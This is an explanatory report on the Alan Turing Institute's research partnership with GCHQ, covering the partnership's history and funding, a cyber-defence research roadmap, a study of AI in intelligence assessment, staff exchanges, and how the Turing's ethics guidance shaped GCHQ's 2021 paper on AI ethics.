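# The Alan Turing Institute's research partnership with GCHQ on AI and data science

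## Who are the two partners, and what did they agree?

The Alan Turing Institute (the Turing) is the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, a charity with offices in the British Library in London. Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. They have been research partners since August 2015, when the Turing was weeks old. The partnership began with a brief public statement about training and data analysis methods. In 2017 it became part of a larger defence and security programme, which brought in the Ministry of Defence and MI5, the domestic security service. The public learned of MI5's involvement later. Much of the work is secret, so the partners' announcements and the Turing's accounts are the main evidence of what they agreed.

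### The two institutions

George Osborne, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced £42 million for a data science institute in his March 2014 budget, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute gets down to work*. Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London) founded it a year later with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder. Each university put in £5 million, and the institute began operations on 22 July 2015, according to a University of Cambridge announcement that summer. It is named after Alan Turing, the mathematician who broke German codes at Bletchley Park in the Second World War. The institute added artificial intelligence to its original remit of data science in 2017 on a government recommendation, and eight more universities joined in 2018, according to an institutional profile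 on The Conversation.

The Alan Turing Institute is a charity. Its object, as quoted in its *Annual Report 2024-25*, is "the furtherance of education for the public benefit" in the data sciences, particularly through research, knowledge exchange and public engagement. All its work, including work for an intelligence agency, has to fit that purpose. The charity has six members, the five founding universities and EPSRC, and each may nominate one trustee. Until 2024 the founders' appointees had to form a majority of the board. Under the present articles there must be at least as many independent trustees as founders' appointees, and an independent chair has the casting vote. GCHQ is not a member, so it has no right of its own to nominate a trustee.

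GCHQ, which has its headquarters in Cheltenham, gathers intelligence from communications and other electronic signals. It is the successor to the wartime organisation at Bletchley Park. It also does defensive work, which in 2015 was the job of CESG, its information security arm. Since 2016 this has been the job of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ that deals openly with companies and the public. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 defines GCHQ's functions and confines them to national security, the country's economic well-being and serious crime. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 governs interception, hacking and the collection of data in bulk. An intrusion must be necessary (it serves a lawful purpose that less intrusive means cannot) and proportionate (its value justifies it). The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office audits how the agencies use these powers.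 Research on general statistical methods needs no warrant, but handling intercepted messages falls under these rules, so the legal requirements for a research project depend heavily on whether it uses GCHQ's real data.

### The agreement of August 2015

The Alan Turing Institute announced the partnership on 4 August 2015, along with its first director and its first outside funding. In its own notice the next day, GCHQ (2015) said the two bodies had "agreed in principle" to work together, and with the wider national security community, for the benefit of data science research in the UK. They would cooperate on training and on research into analytical methods that might be used in "open access and commercial environments".

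The notice does not define either of those environments. The partners seem to have meant methods that academics could publish and businesses could use, rather than tools for secret systems. "In principle" is also a weak commitment, and the notice contains no budget, duration or list of projects. The launch announcement that the University of Cambridge carried listed a formally approved £10 million from the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that supports engineering research, but no sum for GCHQ.

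Howard Covington, the Turing's chairman, said in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Alan Turing Institute and GCHQ embark on Big Data research* that GCHQ would back joint research on scientific questions that interested both sides, with "a broad spectrum of possible applications". He added that CESG, GCHQ's security specialists, would advise the Turing "on our own data and information risk policies and practices". This advice would help the new institute look after the data it held, and did not involve the Turing in GCHQ's security work.

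GCHQ's director, Robert Hannigan, spoke mostly about the benefits to his own staff. He said the institute would allow researchers at GCHQ and elsewhere in defence and national security to work "with the best in the field" and to share and develop their own techniques. He linked this to the government's National Cyber Security Strategy. He also told Computer Weekly that naming an institute for big data and algorithms after Turing was a fitting tribute.

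GCHQ's notice limits the research to methods for open and commercial settings, while Hannigan expected the work to improve GCHQ's own techniques. Both can be true, because a technique for spotting an unusual cluster in a network of bank payments will often work on a network of telephone calls, and anyone, including GCHQ, can use a published technique. The notice therefore limits the kind of research the partners would do together, but not what GCHQ might later do with the results.

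None of the launch statements mentions GCHQ's operational data or classified research, or explains whether GCHQ could delay or prevent publication. The 2015 notice is therefore neither evidence that Turing researchers worked on intercepted communications nor a promise that they never would.

### The defence and security programme

The arrangement gained a formal structure two years later, on 28 June 2017, when the Turing announced a collaboration with GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence. Research Professional News reported that two defence bodies would take part: the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research organisation, and Joint Forces Command, which managed capabilities shared by the army, navy and air force. The partners would work on data science methods and techniques, and were also jointly interested in intelligent data systems, securing cyberspace, and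 data privacy and trust.

Mark Briers became the programme's director. He had spent more than 16 years in the defence and security sector, directing research in statistical data analysis, according to *Mark Briers*, a speaker profile from the technology festival CogX. His Cambridge doctorate was on sequential Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a hidden, changing quantity, such as the position of a moving object, from a stream of noisy measurements. By 2019 the programme's research ranged from cloud security to Arabic sentiment analysis, according to *Defence & Security at Turing* (2019), a University of Exeter seminar notice.

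The stated purpose had also changed. C2D3, the University of Cambridge's centre for data-driven discovery, carried a recruitment notice for the programme that gave three aims: to help defence and national security agencies keep the public safe; to make individuals, businesses and other organisations more secure and guard their privacy; and to spread the benefits of new technology around the world. The second and third are consistent with the 2015 notice. The first goes further, since it makes support for the agencies' own mission a purpose of the research.

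The programme also made it harder to tell which body wanted which work. In 2015 there was one agreement with one agency, but from 2017 a project might serve GCHQ, Dstl, another part of the Ministry of Defence or several of them at once. The C2D3 notice lists GCHQ (including the NCSC), Dstl and Defence Digital, the ministry's information technology organisation, as representatives of a single "defence & security community". A project that the Turing attributes to that community, or to "national security partners", may not have involved GCHQ.

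Such a list can be incomplete. In 2022 MI5 and the Turing jointly announced that they had already been working together within the programme. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the work went back to 2017, though the reporter's use of "presumably" suggests that at least part of this dating was inferred. The two organisations said they were going public to allow "closer working" with the institute and its academics. Ken McCallum, MI5's director general, said clues to threats lie hidden in "ever-more fragmented data" and called artificial intelligence a vital capability for the service.

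It is unclear when MI5 joined. On its website, the Alan Turing Institute (2024) describes a strategic partnership with GCHQ, Dstl, the Ministry of Defence "and more recently MI5". If MI5 was involved from the start, "more recently" presumably refers to when its role became public or formal, not to when the work began. By The Stack's dating, MI5 took part for about five years before the public heard of its involvement.

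### What a strategic partner does

The Alan Turing Institute calls the organisations with which it has its closest and longest relationships "strategic partners". Its *Annual Report 2021–22* (2022) lists eight, including the consultancy Accenture, the drug company Roche and the Office for National Statistics. GCHQ shares an entry, "UK Defence & Security", with Dstl and the Ministry of Defence. By 2024–25 there were nine strategic partners among roughly 40 active partnerships, and the "UK Defence & Security" entry also included MI5.

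Strategic partners have seats on an advisory group, the Strategic Partners Board. In 2021–22 its task was to advise the Alan Turing Institute's director on the content and use of the research, and to look for new opportunities. According to the institute's latest description, the board advises the trustees and senior managers on the whole research portfolio, in line with the institute's charitable objectives. Neither description gives the partners a vote. The trustees set the institute's aims and strategic direction, and the chief executive runs it from day to day.

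Formal authority over the research therefore lies with the Turing, but in practice the partners seem to negotiate the research questions. The 2017 announcement referred to areas of joint interest, as Covington had in 2015, and the latest annual report describes the strategic partnerships as a way to "co-develop applied research". Funding also gives a partner influence outside the formal governance structure, because an organisation that pays for research under contract normally has a say in what the contract covers. The published arrangements don't show how much say GCHQ has had in any particular project.

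### The money

Most of the Alan Turing Institute's named partners pay it through research grants, which its accounts list individually. The accounts for the year to March 2022 record £1 million from Roche, £984,228 from the Lloyd's Register Foundation and £800,178 from Accenture. They have no such entry for GCHQ, or for UK Defence and Security as a group.

The Institute, a charity, runs its defence and security programme through Turing Innovations Limited, a trading company it wholly owns. Charities commonly use such companies for contract work and receive the profits as donations, as the Institute does. In 2024–25 the Institute charged the company £8.5 million for staff and other costs, and the company donated £980,109 to the Institute.

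Turing Innovations' income grew from £2.7 million in 2021–22 to £14.4 million in 2024–25, when it made up 29 per cent of the group's total. EPSRC's core grant, the largest single source of public money, was £17.8 million that year. The accounts describe the company as the recipient of income from "the defence and security partnership", but they do not state that all its income came from there, so the £14.4 million is only an indication of the programme's scale.

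A second set of figures, from the Charity Commission's public register, supports this. *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* lists government contracts separately from government grants, and the percentages below are calculated from its figures.

| Year to 31 March | Total income | Income from government contracts | Contracts as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £37.27m | £2.86m | 8% |
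| 2022 | £51.07m | £2.67m | 5% |
| 2023 | £52.45m | £5.63m | 11% |
| 2024 | £45.04m | £9.02m | 20% |
| 2025 | £48.97m | £12.94m | 26% |

Contract income more than quadrupled in four years, while total income rose by less than a third. Contract income was close to that of Turing Innovations in both 2022 and 2025, which suggests that the two largely overlap and that defence and security work drove the increase. The register does not break the contracts down by department, so this is an inference. The growth came before the 2026 review in which UKRI, the state funding body that includes EPSRC, set out to make the Turing serve national needs in "resilience, security and defence" (UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*).

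The accounts for 2021–22 and 2024–25 do not give GCHQ's own share. The 2024–25 accounts do give an exact figure, £1,011,760, for DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation, so general secrecy about defence clients cannot fully explain the omission. The only sum in those accounts linked by name to any part of GCHQ is a grant of £477,337 that the Alan Turing Institute awarded to the National Cyber Security Centre in 2024–25, after none the year before. The accounts list it among grants to other institutions, mostly universities, and do not state its purpose.

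## What research and exchange of people has the partnership produced?

At least two substantial publications are tied to GCHQ by name. GCHQ's cyber security arm helped the Turing develop a 2020 plan for research on AI in cyber defence, and GCHQ and another government body jointly commissioned a 2024 study of AI in intelligence assessment. Much of the other known work is shared among several partners or involves "national security partners" whom the Turing does not name. GCHQ has also offered internships to doctoral students through the Turing, and the Turing recruits engineers for a security-cleared team in Cheltenham, where GCHQ has its headquarters.

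### The roadmap for active cyber defence

In 2020 the Turing published *Robust artificial intelligence for active cyber defence*, a roadmap for research on automating a network's defences so that they can keep up with automated attacks. GCHQ's 2021 paper on AI ethics, *Pioneering a New National Security*, says the agency had been "working with the Alan Turing Institute" to develop the roadmap. *Prospective Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Active Cyber Defence* (Dhir, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues, 2021) is an update by researchers at the Turing and Imperial College London. Its abstract credits the NCSC and Dstl with "expert guidance", while its main text calls the roadmap a collaboration with them. GCHQ therefore at least advised on the roadmap, and probably helped to decide what went into it.

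The roadmap set out three uses for AI: monitoring, protecting and repairing a network automatically; helping staff plan their security; and attacking the network as a test to find weak points before a real intruder did. Dhir and colleagues, including the defence programme's director, Mark Briers, took up two of the roadmap's projects and explained how a defensive system might work.

Such a system would first have to log signs of a possible break-in over time, such as suspicious files or internet addresses, and judge from the sequence whether the activity was innocent or malicious. This is difficult because the defender, despite knowing the network's layout, does not know which machines the intruder already controls. The intruder starts with incomplete knowledge of the layout and learns more with each machine it captures.

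The software would learn how to respond through reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. At each step it takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, which can be negative. After many rounds it learns which actions tend to bring higher rewards. The researchers had proposed a simple simulator for this, in which each device on a company network has a level of protection, vulnerabilities and login credentials. A simulated attacker moves from device to device towards a target, such as the server that manages user accounts, while a central controller tries to stop it.

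Reinforcement learning systems had already beaten people at board and video games, but Dhir and colleagues explain that defending a network is harder because an attacker, unlike a chess player, follows no agreed rules and can change methods at any time. A defence that works against one attacker may therefore fail against the next. In their game, the defender can only delay the attacker, not win outright. Each defensive action also has a downside, because locking down a machine often makes it less useful to its owner.

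The second method, causal inference, would help the system choose where to intervene. Ordinary machine learning estimates *p(y | x)*, the probability of an outcome *y* when *x* is observed. A defender needs *p(y | do(X = x))*, the probability of *y* if someone deliberately sets *X* to *x*. The two can differ greatly. For example, disconnected computers might be infected more often than others because staff disconnect the ones they suspect, not because disconnecting a computer infects it.

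The researchers applied this idea to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Specialists at the NCSC and Dstl drew a diagram of how some of these tactics might cause one another. This diagram is the clearest technical contribution by any part of GCHQ in the paper. In one version, an outside server directs the malicious software as it moves through the network. In another, the intruder tells the software what to collect but does not directly control its movement. Cutting the outside connection should stop the movement in the first case but not in the second, so a defender who knew the causal structure could choose a better response and anticipate the attacker's next step.

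As for action, the paper discusses defensive programs that would travel around the network, share what they had learned about attacks and keep each device healthy. Intruders could attack these programs too. If one central program controlled them all, an intruder who captured it could turn the defences against their owner. Independent programs would reduce that danger, but every device would still need a way to check that a visiting program was genuine. The user would choose how much autonomy the system had.

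Records from real networks rarely show whether or when an attack took place, so software has no reliable answers to learn from. The records also cannot show what would have happened under a different defence. Researchers therefore need simulations, and Dhir and colleagues wanted more realistic ones, ideally based on observations from real organisations. They also called for several years of investment from government and industry. Their position paper reports no trial of a finished defence.

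CETaS, the Turing's policy research centre on technology and national security, returned to autonomous cyber defence with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) set out a route "from lab to ops" in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*. They saw room for agents to handle more defensive actions and more complicated networks but, according to CSET's summary, considered autonomous defence a long-term goal, still years away. The Turing also set up a research centre, AI for Cyber Defence. One of its leaders says in a Turing speaker profile that it builds autonomous agents with reinforcement learning and large language models.

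In May 2026, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, announced the agency's own plan for a national cyber defence system that would use AI agents to spot threats to critical infrastructure, including airlines and telecoms. The agency hoped to have it running within five years, according to ITPro's *UK wants an AI-powered anti-hacking system*. The NCSC later described "red" agents that would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that would defend against attacks as they happened, Futurescot reported. These roles closely match two of the three uses in the 2020 roadmap.

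The resemblance does not prove that one led to the other, and the technology has since changed. The 2021 paper concerned specialised software trained in a simulator. The new work relies at least partly on the most advanced general-purpose models, which a joint centre of the NCSC and the science ministry has been testing for use across government, according to the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. The Cabinet Office has also asked AI companies to contribute to the national system, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The Turing may be involved, but the roadmap does not show that it is.

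A 2026 Alan Turing Institute job advert describes a new programme on critical infrastructure that builds on the AI for Cyber Defence centre. Greenberg, in *Turing Institute Develops AI Cyber Tools to Defend Critical National Infrastructure*, reports that the institute is making two tools to protect such systems. Her article quotes the NCSC on how serious the threat is, not as a partner in the tools.

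### The study of AI in strategic decisions

GCHQ's role is clearer in the second publication, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), which states that GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned the research. The Joint Intelligence Organisation is a government body that combines intelligence with other information into assessments for ministers and senior officials. A UK government news story of 23 April 2024, *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, confirms the commission and describes CETaS, where the authors worked, as independent. The Turing's defence and security programme supported the study. Keast-Butler wrote the foreword with the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, and Sir David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, commented on a draft. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* notes that the views are the authors'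 own.

The researchers asked how analysts should present "AI-enriched intelligence", meaning any insight derived wholly or partly from machine learning, including large language models, to the people who make major national security decisions. The question stems from the Iraq war. Lord Butler's 2004 review found that key judgements about Iraqi weapons had not properly reflected the limits of the underlying intelligence, and British analysts now follow common standards meant to prevent a repeat. AI could bring the problem back if a minister received a confident conclusion without learning that it rested on an unreliable model.

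The researchers worked from June 2023 to January 2024. They reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a fictional threat to an election, using assessments based on the invented output of a machine learning system. The work gave the researchers unusual access to the people who would use such intelligence. However, the groups were small, and the researchers warn that officials may have behaved differently because they knew they were being observed.

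Hughes and colleagues favoured using AI because analysts are supposed to cover the available information comprehensively, and there is now far too much of it for people to read. Refusing to use AI could therefore breach the profession's own standards. But they also found that AI increases the existing uncertainty. Its outputs are probabilities, it can go wrong when its data are incomplete or skewed, and often nobody can explain how it reached a conclusion. If one model's output becomes another's input, errors can accumulate. An AI tool that sorts documents may also keep searching "the same haystack" and miss a threat elsewhere.

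Officials were more willing to trust AI to identify an event than to explain its cause. They also trusted its results more when intelligence from other sources supported them. This is sensible, but checking AI results by hand can use up the time the AI saved. Officials' knowledge of the technology varied widely.

The paper recommended standard wording for the limits of AI, and guidance on when an assessment should mention that AI was used. Under its proposals, the main text of an assessment would be clear to a reader without technical training, with details of the system's performance available on request. Decision-makers would have basic training and the option of an expert briefing before a high-stakes meeting. The paper also recommended a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence analysis, with minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency. The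 body that produced the assessment would remain responsible for weighing a system's accuracy and error rates.

The study left out several matters close to GCHQ's daily work: AI in operational decisions, the use of AI results to justify an investigation or a warrant application, and the risk of an adversary tampering with the systems. It examines how to explain intelligence to people at the top of government, and contains little information about which AI tools GCHQ was using.

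Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, promised only that the government would "carefully consider" the findings. By 2026 GCHQ was bringing AI into its analysis, including translation and processing large amounts of data, according to Digital Watch. In a speech reported by DIGIT, a technology news site, Keast-Butler said the agency was "embedding frontier AI deeper into our operations". This fits the study's case for using AI, but it does not show whether the government adopted the safeguards the study proposed alongside it.

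### Work with several partners

GCHQ's part is harder to identify in projects with more members. An early example is a data study group, a regular Turing event at which researchers spend a week on problems set by outside organisations. Dstl's *Using the power of data science to answer world-wide challenges* (2018) describes one that drew about 70 researchers from universities around the country. Dstl asked them whether machine learning could find vulnerabilities in computer code, and its staff provided technical support. The results were expected to have practical uses and to show where more work with the Turing was needed.

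Dstl described the event as part of wider work with GCHQ and the Turing on defence challenges, but did not credit GCHQ with setting the problem. The event is good evidence of a three-way partnership in early 2018, though the code project belonged to Dstl.

GCHQ has the leading role in the Centre for Human-AI Research and Technology (CHART) in Manchester, and the Turing has a smaller one. GCHQ is launching the centre with the University of Manchester, the University of Salford and Manchester Metropolitan University, and the Turing is one of the "national research partners", according to Telecompaper's *GCHQ, Greater Manchester universities launch human-AI research centre*. Researchers there will study how people and AI can work together, with both national security and the future of work in mind, according to the University of Manchester's *GCHQ and Greater Manchester universities launch major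 new human-AI research centre*.

The location makes sense for GCHQ because Manchester was already one of its three main hubs in 2021. The centre also shows that the agency does not depend on the Turing to reach academic researchers, since it can go to universities directly and include the Turing as one of several partners.

### Work for unnamed agencies

In 2024 the Alan Turing Institute invited outside researchers to propose projects on the security of AI systems. Its call for proposals, the *Defence & Security Grand Challenge*, offered £50,000 to £200,000 for each project, to be finished by the end of March 2025. The work was part of a multi-year programme, carried out "closely with UK Government agencies", and was meant to lead to usable machine learning tools.

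Many of the questions were mathematical, such as whether an attacker could reconstruct private training data from a finished model, and whether a defender could detect a subtle change to a model from its behaviour alone or prove which data it had been trained on. The Turing encouraged applicants to report dead ends, which academic papers usually leave out. It planned to give technical research on cyberattacks by AI lower priority in the first year, partly because such work could be sensitive.

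These subjects would clearly interest GCHQ, and the call cites NCSC guidelines on monitoring AI models, but anyone can cite published guidelines, and "UK Government agencies" could mean several organisations. Proposals were due before the government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024. The laboratory works on the same subject, but the call doesn't show what the Turing or GCHQ does there, or whether this programme became part of it.

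### Internships and the team in Cheltenham

The best-documented route from the Turing into GCHQ is for doctoral students. C2D3's *Turing Internship Network (TIN)*, an undated notice that seems to come from the pandemic, lists internships of four to six months at GCHQ and the NCSC. The Turing matched students with projects, and the host organisation supervised and paid them. Applicants needed the right to work in the UK and had to be studying for a doctorate with a large element of data science, AI, mathematics or statistics. They had to pause their studies during the internship.

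The interns were to work remotely, with possible visits to the office, which suggests their projects did not need GCHQ's secret systems, at least while the restrictions lasted. The same notice offered places at a transport research company, so the network covered more than security work.

The Turing offered undergraduates up to eight paid places on a scheme running from 6 July to 28 August 2026, according to a notice carried by C2D3. The students would practise data science and AI methods used in defence and national security and learn about careers in the field. The Turing ran the scheme with its "Defence and National Security partners", so some students may have worked with GCHQ, but the notice does not name the agency.

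Turing Integrated Research Engineering (TIRE) is a more permanent arrangement. Its members are Turing employees who build software and machine learning models for the institute's national security partners. In September 2026 the institute advertised a permanent post at Hub8 MX, a shared workspace in Cheltenham, for £57,000 to £62,000 a year. A more senior post there paid £82,500. Both required a doctorate or equivalent experience, as well as professional experience of advanced programming and statistical or similar methods.

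Candidates also had to be eligible for Developed Vetting, a high level of government security clearance. They had to give their present nationality, nationality at birth and place of birth, and confirm that they had lived in the UK for the past ten years or explain any absence. The Turing would pass the successful candidate's name, date of birth and home address to "HMG Defence and Security Partners", who would check them before appointment.

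The adverts do not mention GCHQ. The location and the clearance make it a very likely partner, but the team may serve others too, and the adverts do not show which of its projects are for GCHQ. Not all of the team's work is secret, since engineers may publish research and software, and they help interns write papers. In its advert for the senior role, the Alan Turing Institute also asks for someone who can deal with "clients" and balance "client value with research outputs". This is much closer to contract engineering than to the research on open and commercial methods that GCHQ announced in 2015.

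There is less evidence of people moving from GCHQ to the Turing. In 2015 Robert Hannigan hoped that GCHQ's researchers would work alongside the best in the field. In its 2021 paper, GCHQ mentions "loaning our best people" to help wider government, but not secondments to the Turing.

Two fellowship schemes are easy to confuse with these arrangements. GCHQ has its own National Resilience fellowships, and the Royal Academy of Engineering runs postdoctoral fellowships for the UK intelligence community. The Academy's fellowships support unclassified basic research on subjects that interest the agencies, according to its *Reliable AI for security in a shifting world*. A fellow may work on AI for cyber defence, as the Turing's researchers do, without the Turing having any part in the award.

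## How did the Turing's work shape GCHQ's 2021 paper on AI ethics?

GCHQ took much of the vocabulary for its 2021 paper on AI ethics from the Turing, especially for its account of fairness. The safeguards for intelligence work came mostly from existing law and from a study that GCHQ commissioned from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank. GCHQ left out parts of the Turing's approach, including public consultation on individual AI projects. The paper mainly states intentions and contains few tests that an outsider could apply to a particular system.

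### The paper and its debts to the Turing

GCHQ published *Pioneering a New National Security* in February 2021 to explain how it meant to use AI and to invite debate, calling the paper "the first step of a much longer journey". Much of the paper introduces machine learning to general readers, with examples of how AI could help against cyber attacks, child sexual abuse, trafficking and foreign disinformation. The examples are possible uses and don't show that GCHQ had such tools in operation.

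In the paper, GCHQ says it supported the Turing's creation in 2015 and, as a strategic partner, gives "expert support" to its research programme. It says it was sponsoring work on the ethical questions around AI through the Turing and other civil society institutions, and using the Turing's "groundbreaking work" to shape an AI Ethical Code of Practice for its own software developers. GCHQ does not explain in the paper what its support in 2015 consisted of, or name the ethics projects it sponsored.

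GCHQ names only one Turing work on ethics, David Leslie's guide for the public sector, *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019). The Turing produced it with the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Government Digital Service, and it became official guidance, according to The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024). The Turing's Public Policy Programme alone supported the work. GCHQ's partnership runs through a different programme, defence and security, so the guide did not come from that partnership. Any public body could have used it in the same way.

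### What the Turing guide asks for

Leslie begins with four values: respect for people's dignity, sincere and open connection with others, care for everyone's wellbeing, and protection of justice and the public interest. These values draw on medical ethics and human rights. A team should consider them before it builds anything, to decide whether the project is ethically permissible.

Four principles then guide the design and use of the system:

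- Fairness means, at a minimum, that the system does not cause discriminatory harm. The data should represent the population, the design should use reasonable factors, the outcomes should not fall unjustly on one group, and staff should apply the results without bias.
- Accountability means that a person can answer for every stage of the work, and that records allow others to audit it.
- Sustainability covers the system's effects on society as well as its technical safety, which includes accuracy, reliability, security and robustness.
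- Transparency means that the team can explain a result in plain language to the people it affects, and can justify both the result and the process behind it.

The third part is a governance process that turns these ideas into tasks, each assigned to particular people at a particular stage, with set review dates and a log. The team also writes a factsheet about its data, publishes its chosen definition of fairness, and completes a Stakeholder Impact Assessment, which examines whom the system might harm and how. It revisits this assessment before launch and again when the system is in use. Leslie wanted teams to publish the assessment before launch and consult the public, but accepted some secrecy where confidentiality was justified or where openness would help people cheat the system.

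### What GCHQ kept, dropped and added

GCHQ discusses the ethical challenges under four headings: fairness, empowerment, transparency and accountability, and privacy. The table compares them with the Turing guide.

| Subject | Turing guide | GCHQ's 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Fair data, design, outcomes and implementation | Fair data, design and outcomes |
| Accountability and transparency | Two principles, with explanations for the people affected | One heading, with explanations mainly for analysts and overseers |
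| Sustainability | Social impact and technical safety | No heading, but some technical safety elsewhere |
| Human control | Part of fairness and accountability | A separate heading, "empowerment" |
| Privacy | One of several possible harms | A separate heading, with legal tests |
| Public involvement | Consultation on individual projects | General discussions with outside experts |

Fairness is the closest match, since GCHQ uses three of the Turing's four labels with similar meanings. It leaves out the fourth, implementation fairness, which concerns staff who trust a system too much or ignore it altogether. GCHQ covers part of this under "empowerment", where it promises training and warns that badly designed AI can hide the software's role in a decision. But GCHQ wants to empower its own decision-makers, while Leslie's value of respect is about protecting the freedom of the people a system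 affects.

GCHQ's paper keeps little of the social half of sustainability. GCHQ plans to maintain its systems and keep them secure, but it has no equivalent of the Stakeholder Impact Assessment. It could not consult suspected traffickers about a tool for finding them, but it could have proposed a confidential version of the assessment, in which outsiders with security clearance questioned the plans on the public's behalf.

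GCHQ is also more willing than Leslie to use models that people cannot fully explain. Leslie advises against using a model with social or demographic data if it is too complex for anyone to confirm that it does not discriminate. GCHQ notes that such techniques are often among the most powerful available. It would test their validity and reliability, and use methods for explaining their results "where appropriate". This is a weaker rule, because a model can perform well in tests overall and still be unfair to a small group.

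Drawing on its own experience, GCHQ explicitly added one cause, poor cyber security, to the Turing's account of how AI causes harm. Poor security can let an adversary change a system's behaviour or learn about its users. In the Turing's account, harm occurs when people use a system outside its original purpose, when designers fail to resolve technical risks such as bias, or when nobody foresees the damage. GCHQ's wording of these three causes closely follows the UK Government's *A guide to using AI in the public sector*, which summarised the Turing guide in January 2020, so GCHQ may have worked partly from the summary. Leslie had already covered security in the full guide, including altered inputs that trick a model and attacks that corrupt its training data, but GCHQ gave it more prominence.

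Leslie lists deliberate "abuse" among the causes of harm, but the government summary covers only involuntary harm, and GCHQ's list is much the same. The only people in it who clearly intend harm are outside attackers. It does not explicitly include deliberate abuse by an agency's own staff, although the laws and audits that GCHQ describes elsewhere in the paper would apply to such abuse.

### What came from the RUSI study

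*Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020) examined how British intelligence agencies might use AI and what rules they would need. GCHQ funded the study. The researchers held confidential interviews and focus groups with people from the agencies, the police, companies, universities and civil society. They omitted or reworded some sensitive material in consultation with their project partners, but wrote that this did not influence their conclusions.

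GCHQ credits RUSI, among other research partners, with advocating "augmented intelligence". In this approach, software gathers information and flags what seems important, and a human analyst decides what to do. Babuta and colleagues, writing for RUSI, quoted the term from staff at Palantir, a data analysis company, and from Cressida Dick, then head of the Metropolitan Police.

They preferred it to software that tries to predict whether a particular person will commit a terrorist attack. Such attacks are rare, so a model has few past cases to learn from, and attackers' backgrounds and motives vary so much that there is no consistent profile. GCHQ shared the concern about predicting individuals' behaviour. It also adopted, in very similar words, RUSI's recommendation that users without technical training should be able to interpret margins of error and uncertainty.

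Babuta and colleagues also wanted agencies to reassess whether an intrusion on privacy was necessary and proportionate whenever they applied AI to data they already held. Existing authorisation processes concentrated on the collection of data, but a new method of analysis can reveal much more about people from the same data. GCHQ's paper contains a similar commitment, which did not come only from the RUSI study, since GCHQ's analysts already had to justify each search of bulk data.

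GCHQ took a less firm position than RUSI on two other points. Babuta and colleagues warned of "cumulative intrusion", where several systems each reveal a little about someone but together reveal a great deal, and said agencies needed to monitor it. GCHQ mentions the risk but does not promise to monitor it. The researchers also concluded that agencies should not assume analysis by a machine is less intrusive than reading by a person. Automation can reduce the number of private messages that people see, but European courts have long held that collecting and storing personal data can itself infringe rights. GCHQ presents both views on whether automation is less intrusive without choosing between them.

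### The safeguards applied to a trafficking tool

GCHQ suggests that AI could map trafficking networks by linking people, accounts and transactions. This example helps to show how GCHQ's general safeguards would work in practice, though GCHQ doesn't describe them for this tool specifically.

Before training the tool on payment records and phone contacts that GCHQ had already collected, developers would have to assess whether this was necessary and proportionate. Fighting serious crime is a lawful purpose for GCHQ, but there must also be no reasonable prospect of getting the information by other means. If invented data would train the tool equally well, it would be hard to justify using real people's records. The developers would also have to weigh the tool's likely value against the intrusion, which would affect many people with no connection to trafficking.

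A second assessment would be necessary before anyone used the finished tool on operational data, because searching new records for suspects affects different people, and in different ways, than training a model on old records.

The developers would also have to check for bias. If past investigations had concentrated on one nationality, the tool might learn to treat that nationality as a sign of guilt. GCHQ says it is best practice to document at the start what fairness would look like and to monitor it throughout the project, but GCHQ does not choose a definition of fairness. Leslie lists six and warns that they can conflict. For example, if a tool detected the same share of traffickers and wrongly flagged the same share of innocent people in two communities, its warnings would still be less reliable in the community where trafficking was rarer.

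The analyst would then need to understand how often the tool was wrong. Suppose it examines a million accounts, of which 100 belong to traffickers. It finds 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other accounts. The analyst receives about 1,090 warnings, and roughly eleven out of twelve are false, even though the tool classifies 99.9 per cent of accounts correctly. This is why GCHQ wants uncertainty to be clear to users and an AI system's conclusions about a person to be only part of the evidence.

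Under the augmented intelligence model, the tool could flag a group of accounts to the analyst but could not act against their owners. It would also need a recorded lifecycle plan, because its performance could decline. For example, if traffickers moved from bank transfers to cryptocurrency, a tool trained on bank records would miss more and more of them.

Finally, GCHQ would make the assessments of necessity and proportionality available to IPCO for audit. IPCO's scrutiny can have consequences. Babuta and colleagues recount that IPCO reprimanded MI5 in 2019 for "unlawful" handling of personal data. GCHQ does not say whether IPCO would also examine bias tests and error rates.

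The paper sets no maximum rate of false warnings, no standard for weighing intrusion against value and no point at which a tool whose performance is declining must be withdrawn. Two teams could therefore follow the paper faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same tool. Some flexibility is sensible, since a mistake in deciding which document to read first matters less than one that leads to action against a person. But GCHQ could have given examples of acceptable and unacceptable results, or named the official who would decide.

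Cyber defence is an exception to the emphasis on human decisions. GCHQ argues that defences often have to respond almost instantly, and that few analysts would want a firewall to wait for someone's approval. Acting without approval is reasonable for blocking a suspicious connection, which staff can easily reverse, but less obviously so for disconnecting a hospital's network. GCHQ does not explain where the exception ends.

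### Ethics or human rights?

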